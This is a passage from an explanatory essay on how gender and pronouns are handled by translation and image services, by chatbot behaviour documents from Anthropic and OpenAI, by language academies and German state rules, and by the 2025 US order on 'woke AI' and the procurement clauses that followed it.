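The method also becomes impractical for longer texts, because each additional person of unknown gender doubles the number of versions. The sentence about the doctor and the tired nurse needs four, and a page about ten such people would need 1,024. In April 2024, Google's help page *Get gendered translations* listed several languages with pairs for single words, but fewer with pairs for short phrases and sentences. Longer texts therefore still depended on the system's default gender. The pairs appear in alphabetical order of their labels, which puts "feminine" before "masculine"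 in English. Although this order seems impartial, anyone who always copies the first result will call every doctor "she".

Zahraei and Emami's 2025 study found that Google Translate still strongly favored masculine pronouns in sentences about leadership. Either the paired translations did not cover those sentences, or the version the researchers used did not show paired translations.

### "Person" instead of "man" or "woman"

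In 2020, Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in Cloud Vision, a service that other companies use to identify what is in a picture. Google told VentureBeat that it made the change because "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance".

People often guess a stranger's gender correctly, so the statement is too strong if it means that appearance provides no evidence. The case for the change depends on who gets misclassified. Biometric Update describes a 2019 University of Colorado Boulder study that tested commercial image software on more than 2,000 Instagram pictures. The software misclassified trans men about 30% of the time, and it misclassified non-binary people every time because its only options were male and female.

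Removing the labels to counter bias prevented these errors but also made the service less useful. A newspaper could no longer use the labels to find pictures of women in its archive, or to check for bias by estimating how many of its photographs of surgeons show women.

Google's announcement covered only Cloud Vision, and it is unclear whether that service still omits the gender labels in 2026. Newer models describe pictures in whole sentences, so their developers can't remove gendered words by deleting labels from a list. They can train a model to write "the person", but the models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested wrote "the person" and still guessed "male" for most hairdressers when asked about gender.

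### Written rules for chatbots

Chatbot developers also write documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use them in training. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic used to train its Claude models with a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. A model picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle, and the training makes answers like the chosen one more likely.

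The criterion "least sexist" doesn't determine which pronoun to use for a nurse of unknown gender. "He" goes against the stereotype, "they" avoids the choice, and "she" is right for most nurses. Whichever pronoun the judging model tends to select will become more common, even if nobody at the company has considered the question.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains its reasons. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to work out what a user wants without reading the request too literally or too freely. For example, it says a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. By that standard, Claude shouldn't turn a florist's "he" into "they" while polishing a message. The example is less helpful when Claude has to add a pronoun, as when it rewrites a first-person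 message in a journalistic style.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), gives each instruction a level of authority. Users can override some defaults only with an explicit instruction, but hints in the context can also override the weakest ones, called guidelines. If neutral wording for strangers were a guideline, a user who called a colleague "she" would override it without giving any instruction about pronouns.

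OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganization around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend. The company also removed much of its detailed style guidance and told its models to follow relevant social norms by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But pronoun norms differ between a law firm and a student club, and sometimes between two people in the same office.

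Another new passage explains how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories. A chatbot that remembers a user's colleague goes by "they" could avoid misgendering them in the next email. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that models should also avoid applying such information too broadly or revealing private details. For example, a remembered "he" could reveal to a new reader that someone is trans.

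Neither OpenAI's five values nor Anthropic's account of helpfulness specifies a pronoun for someone of unknown gender. They leave the choice to the model's judgment, which depends on the rest of its training. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models did "not yet fully reflect" the document, and the version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* online in November 2026 contains a similar warning. People still have to count the pronouns a model writes to find out its default.

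### Spelling councils, academies and style guides

Models learn from text written under existing language rules, and companies consult those rules when they write instructions for a language. The main authority on German spelling is the Council for German Orthography, which represents several German-speaking countries and regions. In March 2021 it declined to add the use of the gender star, underscore and colon inside words to the official rules, and it confirmed this decision in July 2023.

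The council supports language that treats everyone with respect, but doubts that spelling alone can achieve this. It wants texts to be easy to read, read aloud and learn from. The star can also cause grammatical problems, as in "Ärzt*in" (doctor), which combines the feminine "Ärztin" with a masculine form that doesn't exist, because a male doctor is an "Arzt". The council's official rules are binding only in schools and public administration, so private companies can use the star. Microsoft's German instructions allow it when a user has already typed it.

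The Royal Spanish Academy objects to unusual punctuation and also considers the new ending in "compañeres" unnecessary. In a 2020 report on the wording of Spain's constitution, it again found no grammatical need to replace masculine generics. Later that year, the academy listed the neutral pronoun "elle" on a web page about words in circulation, then removed the entry within days because readers had taken the listing as approval.

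English has no language academy, so publishers and professional bodies choose their own rules. The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newspapers follow, accepted singular "they" in 2017, but only where rewording would be awkward. The American Psychological Association went further in 2019 and endorsed singular "they" for people who go by "they" and for people whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. *The Chicago Manual of Style* followed in 2024.

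Singular "they" uses an old word and leaves the spelling of every noun alone, whereas the German star and the Spanish "-e" ending change how people write thousands of words. The difference between the authorities therefore doesn't show that the English ones are simply more progressive. German writers who follow the council can still use neutral nouns such as "Pflegekraft", and Spanish writers can reword a sentence. Academies don't always resist new pronouns either, since the Swedish Academy put "hen" in its word list.

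For a model, these decisions matter most when a user asks for correct or formal writing. A German student who wants help with a school essay needs to know that the gender star isn't part of the official spelling, but doesn't need to know this when writing to a friend.

### Government rules for officials

Some German states have turned the council's position into a ban. Since April 2024, Bavaria has forbidden its authorities, schools and universities to use the gender star, the colon, the underscore and similar signs inside words. Officials may still use paired forms such as "Bürgerinnen und Bürger" (female and male citizens) and neutral nouns. Hesse banned such signs in its state administration the same year, and Saxony had already banned them in its schools. In 2019, by contrast, the city of Hanover told its staff to prefer neutral wording and use the star where none was available.

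Supporters of the bans argue that official texts should follow the official spelling and be easy for everyone to read. Opponents reply that the council only declined to recommend the signs, and that a state which says it wants to keep ideology out of language is itself prescribing how people write. The bans also rule out the form that writers most often use to include non-binary people, while still allowing paired forms for women and men.

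These rules apply to what officials write and do not restrict what software may produce. If a Bavarian official asks a chatbot to draft a letter and the draft contains "Bürger*innen", the official has to change the word before sending the letter. The chatbot's developer has broken no rule, and a shopkeeper can send the same draft unchanged.

The US government also has rules for its employees' writing. An order of January 20, 2025, required federal agencies to recognize only two sexes and to remove messages promoting, in the order's words, "gender ideology". Nine days later, the government's personnel office instructed agencies to turn off email features that ask users for their pronouns. These instructions cover forms, websites and staff email.

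### The US order on "woke AI"

A separate order, signed by President Trump on July 23, 2025, covers large language models that federal agencies buy. It was published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The summary in *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, from the AI law database AGORA, lists two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output, unless a user has asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

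One of the order's examples of the problem, as published on the White House website, is a model that advised a user against misgendering anyone, even to prevent a nuclear war. Gizmodo connects this example to questions people asked Google's Gemini in 2024 about Caitlyn Jenner, a former Olympic athlete and trans woman.

The example concerns how a model ranks two harms, not which pronouns it uses. A model could answer that stopping a nuclear war matters more and still call Jenner "she" throughout. The first principle doesn't settle the pronoun either. People who agree with Byrne that "she" conveys sex may think it inaccurate for a trans woman, while those who think pronouns follow gender identity will consider "he" inaccurate. The order does list "transgenderism" among the ideas it objects to, which may lead a cautious developer to avoid the subject.

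The word "intentionally" could matter more for ordinary stories. If a model makes nearly every surgeon a man because most surgeons in its training text were men, nobody encoded that default on purpose. A developer who trains the model to include more women has made a deliberate choice, which an agency might regard as ideological. The rule may therefore discourage developers from correcting learned stereotypes more than it discourages the stereotypes themselves.

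Supporters see the order as a guarantee of accuracy. The activist Christopher Rufo, quoted by the conservative news site The Post Millennial, praised the government for refusing to buy systems that "default to black George Washington" or treat misgendering as worse than nuclear war. The order also describes its aim as limited, stating that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but must not itself buy models that put ideology before truth.

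Critics doubt that the order's effects will stay within the government. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) reports concern that it will encourage technology companies to censor their chatbots, and compares it with China's state-driven approach to AI. A company that sells one model to everyone may find it cheaper to change that model than to maintain a federal version. "Neutral" has no agreed meaning here, so a seller can't be sure that an agency will accept its defaults.

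### From the order to contracts

The order required the White House's budget office to issue guidance, which it did in December 2025. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts for language models, and sellers must supply documents about the model and give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. Disclosure is therefore a large part of compliance. A company that knows its model's default for pronouns can describe that default without having to adopt a particular one.

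The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then drafted a standard contract clause. FedScoop reported in August that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir still had major objections to the draft, and that its "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause around October 1, before completing the formal process for making a regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The final language included some changes that industry groups had requested and took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some people who had commented on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026,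 *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

Later that month, the Defense Department issued guidance to its own purchasing officials. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the guidance as support for the same two principles, although the order allows exceptions for national security systems. As of December 2026, the order is still in force and affects developers mainly through contracts like these.

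An agency could now buy a chatbot that calls a trans employee "she" in a draft letter and still meets the contract's terms. The agency's rules for its own staff, not the purchasing order, determine whether an official may send that letter. Neither the rules nor the order applies to a private customer who gets the same draft from the same model.
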